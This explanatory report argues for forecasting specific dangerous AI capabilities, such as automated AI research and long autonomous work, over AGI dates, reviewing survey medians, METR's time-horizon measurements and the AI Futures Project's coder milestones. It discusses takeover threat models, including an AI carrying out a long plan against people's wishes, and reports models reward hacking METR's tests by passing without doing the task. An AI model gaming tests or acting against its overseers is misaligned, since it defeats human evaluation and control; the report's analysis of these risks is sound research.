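# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities instead of a date for AGI

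## Why a date for AGI says little about danger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive work, though definitions differ widely. An "AI timeline" is a forecast of when such a system, or something like it, will arrive. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed academic AI researchers for such forecasts since 2016. Metaculus, a website where volunteers enter probabilities for future events and revise them as news comes in, has run questions on general AI since 2020. Other forecasters extrapolate from trends in computing power, and the heads of AI companies offer their own dates.

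Much of the interest in dates for AGI comes from worry about harm. People who accept a danger argument, meaning an argument that some AI capability leads to catastrophic harm or loss of human control, use timelines to estimate how long they have to prepare. Many forecasters now doubt that a date for AGI is useful for this, and instead forecast narrower events, such as the arrival of an AI that could replace a company's programmers or one that does AI research unaided.

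### The two-premise argument

The reasoning that joins a timeline to a danger usually goes unstated. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI will arrive by year X.
2. AGI could take control from humans.
3. Therefore, by year X, there will be an AI that could take control from humans.

A date for AGI is a date for danger only if "AGI" means the same thing in the forecast and in the risk argument. Suppose the forecaster means a system that can pass a long conversation test, while the safety researcher means one that can out-plan a government. They could both be right, and the dangerous system could still arrive at a different time. The referent of a word or forecast is the thing in the world it is about, so this mismatch is called a referent gap.

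A forecast of AGI in year X implies danger by year X only if any system that counts as AGI for the forecast could also take control from humans. That premise needs its own evidence. If the forecast system is too weak to take control, year X is too early, and when it passes quietly people may decide the danger was imaginary. If the system is much stronger than it needs to be to do the harm, the danger arrives before X, and anyone who planned around X is late. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 survey made this second complaint about both of the survey's headline milestones, writing that AI "could totally kill literally everyone without us ever getting to observe" either of them.

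The phrase "take control" is also vague. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reprinted an exchange about a forecaster's fear that humanity might soon no longer control its future. When one participant asked what people meant by that, an OpenAI employee replied that some use the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something milder, like a gradual loss of influence.

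According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest AI Impacts survey, the researchers' answers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that future AI progress causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The risk question was about AI progress in general, so it would be a mistake to combine the figures into a 10% chance of catastrophe around 2042. A respondent could have been thinking of a system well short of high-level machine intelligence, or of one that arrives decades after it.

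### What a median forecast is

Most published AGI dates are medians. One forecaster's median is the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A crowd's median combines many such judgements.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows how much a single year leaves out. In August 2025 its 1,741 forecasters had a median of July 2032, but they put a 25% chance on a date before November 2027 and a 25% chance on one after December 2041, including 1.4% on a date later than 2199. "Metaculus predicts AGI in 2032" omits this spread. Because the late tail is long, the average date is also later than the median. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small prediction market that copies the Metaculus rules, has shown an expected date in 2036.

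Anyone who must finish safeguards before the event should arguably care more about the forecast's lower quartile than its median, because a one-in-four chance of being too late is high when the harm is catastrophic.

In its surveys, AI Impacts collects three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. Analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* that both steps require judgement. The resulting "50% year" therefore depends on the analyst's method as well as the respondents' opinions.

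### Seventy years between definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest AGI figures, from April and May 2026. The following spread includes those figures, the two Metaculus questions as listed on July 26, 2026, and the AI Impacts survey.

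| Event | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI": one system passes a fixed set of tests, easier than those in the next row | About 1,800 Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system": one system passes harder tests, among them a two-hour adversarial Turing test and general robotic skills | About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| High-level machine intelligence: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
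| AGI: a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Full automation of labour: for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply | Researchers in the same survey of December 2024 | 2098 |

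Some of this spread comes from who answered and when. The AI Impacts respondents had published at six academic venues in 2023, only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. Their answers were more than 18 months old when the results came out in September 2026. But forecasts also differ by four years between two definitions on Metaculus in the same month, and by 56 years between two wordings in the AI Impacts survey.

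That last gap is odd because occupations are made of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it seems that machines could be built for every occupation. Full automation should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts defines full automation in terms of machines that "could be built", although Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the question as one that also requires economic deployment in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, and according to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the answers are so far apart. The 2023 round had the same gap, with dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. Sarma and colleagues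 note that even within a single definition, the framing of the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Accounting for that condition gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. These figures are rough because medians taken across different people do not multiply exactly. The institute also describes the target in two ways in the same post, with one definition in the table and a footnote about beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

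For an argument about danger, what that definition requires matters more than the date attached to it. A system that wrote software, broke into computers and did AI research better than anyone alive, but taught schoolchildren badly, would not be AGI by this standard. Neither would one that cost twenty times as much as human labour, though a government or a wealthy laboratory might still run it. The same experts expected an AI to complete software tasks that take a skilled human eight hours, with 80% success, by 2030, twenty years before their date for AGI. Many of the developments that a risk argument depends on could happen in between.

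Some people think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might open the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small and loosely sampled, but it gave all its respondents the same definition. Deciding whether Astra counts as AGI would not tell us whether it could take control of anything.

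AGI forecasts have not all moved in the same direction, which weakens the argument that their movement is informative even where the dates themselves are not. The argument has some force, because the AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and now 2042, and Sarma and colleagues find the shift towards earlier dates consistent across several methods and definitions. But the median moved later for the question one would expect to be easiest, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It was December 2026 in December 2024, May 2027 by July 2025, April 2028 in a copy that the Longterm Wiki stored in April 2026, and August 2028 by late July 2026, a shift of 20 months in 19 months.

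This is more likely to reflect the question's wording than a verdict on AI progress. The question requires someone to devise, test and publicly announce a single qualifying system, so a crowd may think the capability is close, or already here, and still doubt that anybody will soon run the prescribed tests. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, and only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and then only a little.

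### Dating the capabilities themselves

The proposal to forecast something other than AGI goes back at least to *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from the early 2020s. The post argues that "AGI" is vague, and that a system's capability matters directly and its generality only indirectly. It considers high-level machine intelligence more clearly defined, but expects it to arrive after the developments worth watching. "Transformative AI", which forecasters had defined by comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution, has a subtler problem. Suppose one year's AI would transform the world over ten years if progress then stopped, and the next year's AI would do so in one year. The later system brings about the transformation, but the earlier one was already capable of it, and the definition leaves unclear which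 of them counts.

The author suggested focusing on specific capabilities, or on the conditions for a catastrophe, and credited part of the idea to others, including Michael Aird. Aird had argued that for some purposes it is more useful to know when earlier capability levels will arrive, in what order and how far apart, than to know the date of transformative AI.

Arguments about AI danger mostly invoke three capabilities, one of which is automating AI research. The argument is that an AI that can do this research builds a better AI, which does the research faster, until capabilities outpace anyone's ability to test or restrain them. The system that finally takes control may be several generations removed from the one that started the process, so the useful date to forecast is when the process starts. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas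 and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about whether explosive growth would follow. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading laboratories, though 25 interviews cannot show how the wider field divides. Forecasters have nonetheless used the same premise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey meant to track a view of the future in which automated research sets off a surge in capabilities and a range of resulting risks. Some forecasters date an earlier step, the automated coder, which is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers.

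Another dangerous capability is acting alone for long periods. An AI that needs a person to restart and correct it every few minutes can do damage, but it cannot carry out a plan that the person would stop. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off once an AI autonomously completes software projects lasting several weeks.

The last milestone is overpowering or outlasting humans, which means winning a conflict with them or keeping the necessary machines and power supplies running without them. This milestone is so close to the catastrophe that predicting its date is nearly the same as predicting the date of the catastrophe. The same is true of the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

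### Relevance, resolvability, forecastability

Forecasting a list of capabilities instead of AGI helps only if the capabilities are better targets. A capability is a relevant target if an argument for danger needs it as a premise. High-level machine intelligence does poorly on this test because no route to catastrophe depends on machines doing every job more cheaply than people.

A forecast is resolvable if informed observers would agree on whether the event has happened. "AGI" fails this test, as the Cybernews poll illustrates, but a precisely described event can fail it too. Read literally, the question of when a computer would first write a book was settled in 1984, when a book was published under the name of a program called Racter. But the book was largely nonsense, and nobody who had wondered when machines would become authors thought it answered the question. Good resolution criteria,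 the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has occurred, have to exclude such cases in advance.

A milestone can be forecast if a measured trend or explicit model leads to it. Without one, a median year only summarizes opinion, and opinion has a poor record in this field. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on recent benchmark results, that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

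The forum post had listed similar virtues, and added that a milestone should ideally depend only on the properties of the AI. The Metaculus question about weakly general AI shows why, because its date now seems to depend on whether anyone holds the test.

One commenter under the forum post suspected that the problem might be insurmountable because nobody knows exactly what an AI with the worrying properties would be like, so nobody can define it well enough to forecast when it will arrive. The objection is strongest for milestones near the end of a danger argument, where the system is least like anything that exists. It is weaker for the ability to act alone for long periods, which today's systems already have to some degree and which researchers can measure in hours.

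## METR's time horizon: how long a task an AI can finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and publishes the best-known measurement of how much they can do unaided. This measurement, called the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the work. The horizon has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2019, so forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach a milestone such as finishing a month-long software project.

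METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty. AI agents (models that have tools and take many steps on their own) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an AI works alone for 16 hours. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

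### How METR measures a horizon

AI models often master a test soon after researchers write it, and scores on the harder replacement are difficult to compare with scores on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody has built a test easy enough to measure what GPT-2 could do in 2019 and hard enough to challenge a model from 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gets around this problem by combining several tests and measuring every task by how long a person needs to do it.

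METR's suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Ninety-seven were software jobs lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trades run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip. A computer can score every task.

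METR then hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The original study used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

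An AI agent attempts each task several times (eight in the original study, six in METR's current procedure), and every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

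p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task, t is the task's length in human time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h × 4^(−1/β).

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope (β) of about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% chance of finishing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of finishing a five-hour one.

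The researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's estimate in the same direction, so it affects the slope less.

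### The series and its doubling times

In January 2026, METR enlarged the test suite to 228 tasks, raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and switched to different testing software (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The table compares the old and new values for some of the leading models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are later readings of METR's chart by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

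| Model | Release | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, revised suite (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Not re-measured |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
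| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | None | About 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) |

The revision mostly lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed. METR's doubling times also depend on the year the fit begins.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Growth per year, revised suite |
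|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days, using old values for models before 2023 | About 4 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | About 7 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | About 17 times |

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks the suite includes. The fastest figure is also based on the fewest models. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* says progress sped up after 2024 but predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies can no longer expand this kind of training so quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

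On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when there is little data. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January values in the table are too high for the newest models. A 20% cut equals a little over a month of progress if horizons double every four months.

### Running out of long tasks

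To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. It had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR would have to build much longer ones.

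The shortage makes it hard to tell whether progress sped up that winter. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had forecast that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Then Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached about five. She concluded that AI agents were unlikely to still be failing half the time at 24-hour tasks by December.

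But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five hours to 66, and its lower end is about the same as the figure for Opus 4.5. Lee therefore thinks the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact, and he quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Cotra also had evidence that does not depend on the curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that, of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. This is good evidence that the model could do day-long tasks, but weak evidence of how much faster progress had become.

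On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at about 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. At that point, METR had no horizons for several other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Forecasters could no longer tell from the chart whether the trend was continuing.

METR published a replacement on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) cover the capabilities that matter for the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, and add in the rest of the title that these "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report from MIT Technology Review, says the new suite includes more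 open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the new suite. This is evidence against a plateau, although human times for tasks this long are usually estimated rather than measured, and any error in the estimates affects the trend.

### From 16 hours to a working month

Many readers treat a one-month time horizon as a landmark, and Kwa and colleagues define a working month as 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. Multiplying 3.4 by the doubling time gives the forecast time to reach a one-month horizon.

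The same calculation works for a stricter success rate. If the five-to-one ratio between 50% and 80% horizons in the original study still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours. That 80% horizon would have to double 5.8 times to reach 167 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
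|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 3 hours at 80% success | 5.8 | 17 months | 23 months | 41 months |

The 89-day and seven-month columns match METR's trends since 2024 and since 2019, and the four-month column is close to its 131-day trend since 2023. Counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, the dates run from March 2027 to late 2029. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At 50% success, even the slowest column now gives a date at the early end of that range.

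These dates assume that the trend continues well beyond the tasks METR had tested when it measured the starting point. An error in that starting point would also shift them. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours, every date in the first row moves forward by one doubling time. The choice of doubling time has a larger effect, moving the same row by 14 months, and measuring one model more carefully cannot settle it.

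### Half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, objects to the chart's 50% success rate. He argues that the main weakness of generative AI is unreliability, which a 50% threshold does not address. Some people, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, had worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph, but Marcus replies that the existing tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success, and more at 95%. He adds that the tasks all involve software, and that much of the recent progress may come from tools such as code interpreters, and less from larger models.

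Under the logistic formula, a model's time horizon falls sharply as the required success rate rises. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the typical slope from the original study would have an 80% horizon of about three hours. If the curve also held for very short tasks, its 95% horizon would be about half an hour and its 99% horizon under five minutes. The last two figures are extrapolations, and Kwa and colleagues did not think they had enough data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

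METR says it does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which doubled every 207 and 204 days respectively in the original study.

This reply is about growth, while Marcus's complaint is mostly about the current level, so both can be right. If the horizons at all success rates double at the same pace, requiring a higher success rate delays a milestone by a fixed number of doublings. Going from 50% to 80% adds 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at a four-month doubling time, and going from 50% to 95% adds nearly five, or about 20 months.

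The assumption that the 50% and 80% horizons double together is less secure for individual models. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that this was about the same as older models. A forecaster who tracked only the 80% horizon would have seen almost no progress, though others considered the model a major advance.

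An AI's chance of success can also differ greatly between tasks near its 50% horizon. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the agent's horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

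### Whose hours

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had earlier questioned the vertical axis. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but says that rating a problem's difficulty by how long a person takes is a flawed premise. A task can take people a long time because it is tedious, but tedium doesn't make it harder for a computer.

On average, the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard AI models find it. Kwa and colleagues found that it accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' success rates. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, and rises almost steadily elsewhere.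 Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The leading models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024, so a doubling time estimated from a trend that includes those years reflects some easier doublings. An extrapolation from 16 hours would be better based on the models that came after, even though there are fewer of them.

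The horizon depends more on whose times are measured than on which curve is fitted to them. METR's contractors came to each task with little or no background, like a new employee or a freelancer. On some of METR's own software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that AI performance matched what the contractors' times predicted. At those ratios, a 16-hour horizon would be between 53 minutes and a little over three hours of a maintainer's time. The sample was small, but it suggests that a manager who takes "16 hours" to mean two days of an experienced employee's work is greatly overestimating what the AI can do.

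METR also averages only the successful human attempts. In the original study, 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. The people who gave up would presumably have needed more time, so the averages make hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the failures included and got values 28% to 47% higher. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

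The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, which supports METR's view that the slope is more trustworthy than the level. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time could be wrong.

### Tidy tasks and acceptable work

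Models sometimes pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and an automatic scorer cannot always detect it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for signs of it in its runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. METR can count such a run as a success because the model passed the test, count it as a failure because the model did not do the task, or discard it. Each choice gives a different horizon, and the difference grows when a model cheats often on the longest tasks, where there are few other runs to outweigh the disputed ones.

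Even when a model succeeds without cheating, people might not accept its work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and other people, and a program can't score the results. METR acknowledges these differences. It reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

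Nathan Witkin draws a harsher conclusion from the same facts in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that it is hard to say what of substance the chart measures. He points out that, by METR's own account, its tasks differ from real ones in that they rarely limit resources or punish mistakes and never involve other agents. He also objects that METR used few human testers and, he thinks, drew too many of them from its staff's own peers.

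Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but their performance on those tasks improved at a similar rate. The evidence that models do much worse on messy tasks is much stronger than the evidence that they improve more slowly on them.

The gap in level looks wide in later tests on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents inside the company succeeded without help on 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

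Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR-based extrapolations overstate how long a task AI can finish in real research, and that the gap is widening. If the gap is widening, the messiness study is no longer reassuring, because it covered models only up to early 2025. But a company's internal figures depend on which tasks its staff give to AI agents. Researchers who trust the agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved.

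In its November update, METR tested judgement more directly. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so it makes sense that progress has been fastest on tasks like those in METR's original suite. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the report, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

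### Which dangers depend on a horizon

The time horizon is useful as a proxy for the capabilities that arguments about AI danger depend on, and it is a better proxy for some of these arguments than for others. None of them has "an AI succeeds at half of all 16-hour software tasks" as a premise.

METR's time horizon best fits the argument about automated AI research. Much of that research is software work that a program can check, and a laboratory can run the same job several times and keep the version that passes, so a 50 per cent success rate may be good enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Witkin, and its forecasts of an automated coder use the horizon that such a system would need. But research also involves deciding what to work on, and the models did worst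 at that in METR's newer tests.

The time horizon is a poorer guide to whether an AI could carry out a long plan against the wishes of the people around it. One visible mistake could end the plan, so Marcus's objection about reliability is much more serious here. A plan with ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time works about one time in nine. The AI would also face people trying to stop it, while the original tasks include no opponents and few penalties for error. An AI could reach a 167-hour horizon on those tasks well before any AI can carry out such a plan.

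The time horizon may understate the risk of misuse. Kwa and colleagues mention the autonomous development of weapons as a reason to track AI autonomy, but a malicious person can restart the AI when it stalls and supply the judgement it lacks. The harm could therefore come at a shorter horizon than the AI would need to do the whole job alone.

AI agents may also achieve some well-specified goals sooner than their measured time horizons would imply. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* cites agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, imperfectly, when their measured horizons were in hours and the same work would have taken people weeks or months. Breaking into a computer system is similar in that the attacker can usually tell at once whether it has worked.

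## The superhuman coder and the automated coder

The AI Futures Project has used two definitions of the point at which AI takes over the programming in AI research. It introduced the superhuman coder in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated programming sets off an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress. In December 2025 it moved to a less demanding milestone, the automated coder.

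### The two definitions

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a superhuman coder as an AI that a leading AI company could run with 5% of its computing budget, in 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers. On average, each copy would finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, including tasks in any researcher's speciality. Speed is measured by how long a task takes to finish, so an AI that typed 30 times faster but had to redo most of its work would not qualify. The tasks include building experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

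For a company with 200 research engineers, this means 6,000 copies, each finishing in one hour a job that would take the best engineer 30 hours. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first such system to have at least the "research taste" (judgement about which experiments are worth running) of a typical researcher at a leading company, but their definition does not require it. Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 5.5 times faster, and Lifland 8.5 times, with ranges from about twice to 20 or 40 times. This speed-up connects the milestone to an argument about danger.

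Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, place the automated coder milestone at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a more exact definition in its calculations. An AI meets this definition if, working alone, it would be as productive as the company's human coders working without AI, assuming the company had it today and could spend 5% of its computing power on it.

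The new definition drops the 30-fold speed, the 30-fold numbers and the comparison with the best engineer. The project explains in a footnote that the automated coder has "a weaker efficiency requirement". The older milestone combined two questions, whether AI can do all of the programming and whether it can do so very quickly and cheaply. A forecaster could be right about the first and wrong by years about the second.

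The automated coder is a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, so its forecast date is earlier even if nothing about AI has changed. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave late 2030 for the automated coder and December 2031 for the superhuman coder. The first date is the median of many simulations and the second comes from a single run with median settings, but they suggest a gap of about a year. Lifland's own median was 2030 for the superhuman coder in April 2025, and January 2030 for the automated coder in August 2026. Since the later forecast gives a similar date for the weaker milestone, his forecast for the superhuman coder has probably moved later.

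The change also weakens the link to danger. By definition, a company with a superhuman coder has an enormous supply of fast programming labour, whereas a company that has just reached the automated coder knows only that its AI could match its former staff. The estimated speed-ups of 5.5 and 8.5 times do not apply to the weaker milestone, so an argument that starts from the automated coder must also show that research then accelerates.

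### Extending the time horizon

The project's first method was to choose the time horizon the milestone would require and extend METR's trend to that point. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they release, and accounted for AI speeding up its own development.

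Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed most about the required horizon. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of working time, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two years. Lifland chose ten years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought a six-month horizon would be enough on real work timed against the best engineers, but METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers less expert, so he required a much longer horizon on METR's scale. Growing from 15 minutes to 1.5 months takes ten doublings, and growing to ten years takes 16. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, ten doublings take less than four years and 16 take six years.

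In April 2026, Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he adopted in the same update. Those six months came entirely from a change in his judgement, since nobody had measured what horizon an automated coder needs.

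The table shows how much the requirement matters. It starts from Mythos Preview's estimated 80% horizon of three hours in May 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. In the middle column, every doubling takes four months. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which is how the 2025 forecast modelled faster-than-exponential growth.

| Required 80% horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
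|---|---|---|
| 1 month | April 2028 | November 2027 |
| 1 year | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| 3 years | January 2030 | August 2028 |
| 10 years | August 2030 | October 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | September 2029 |

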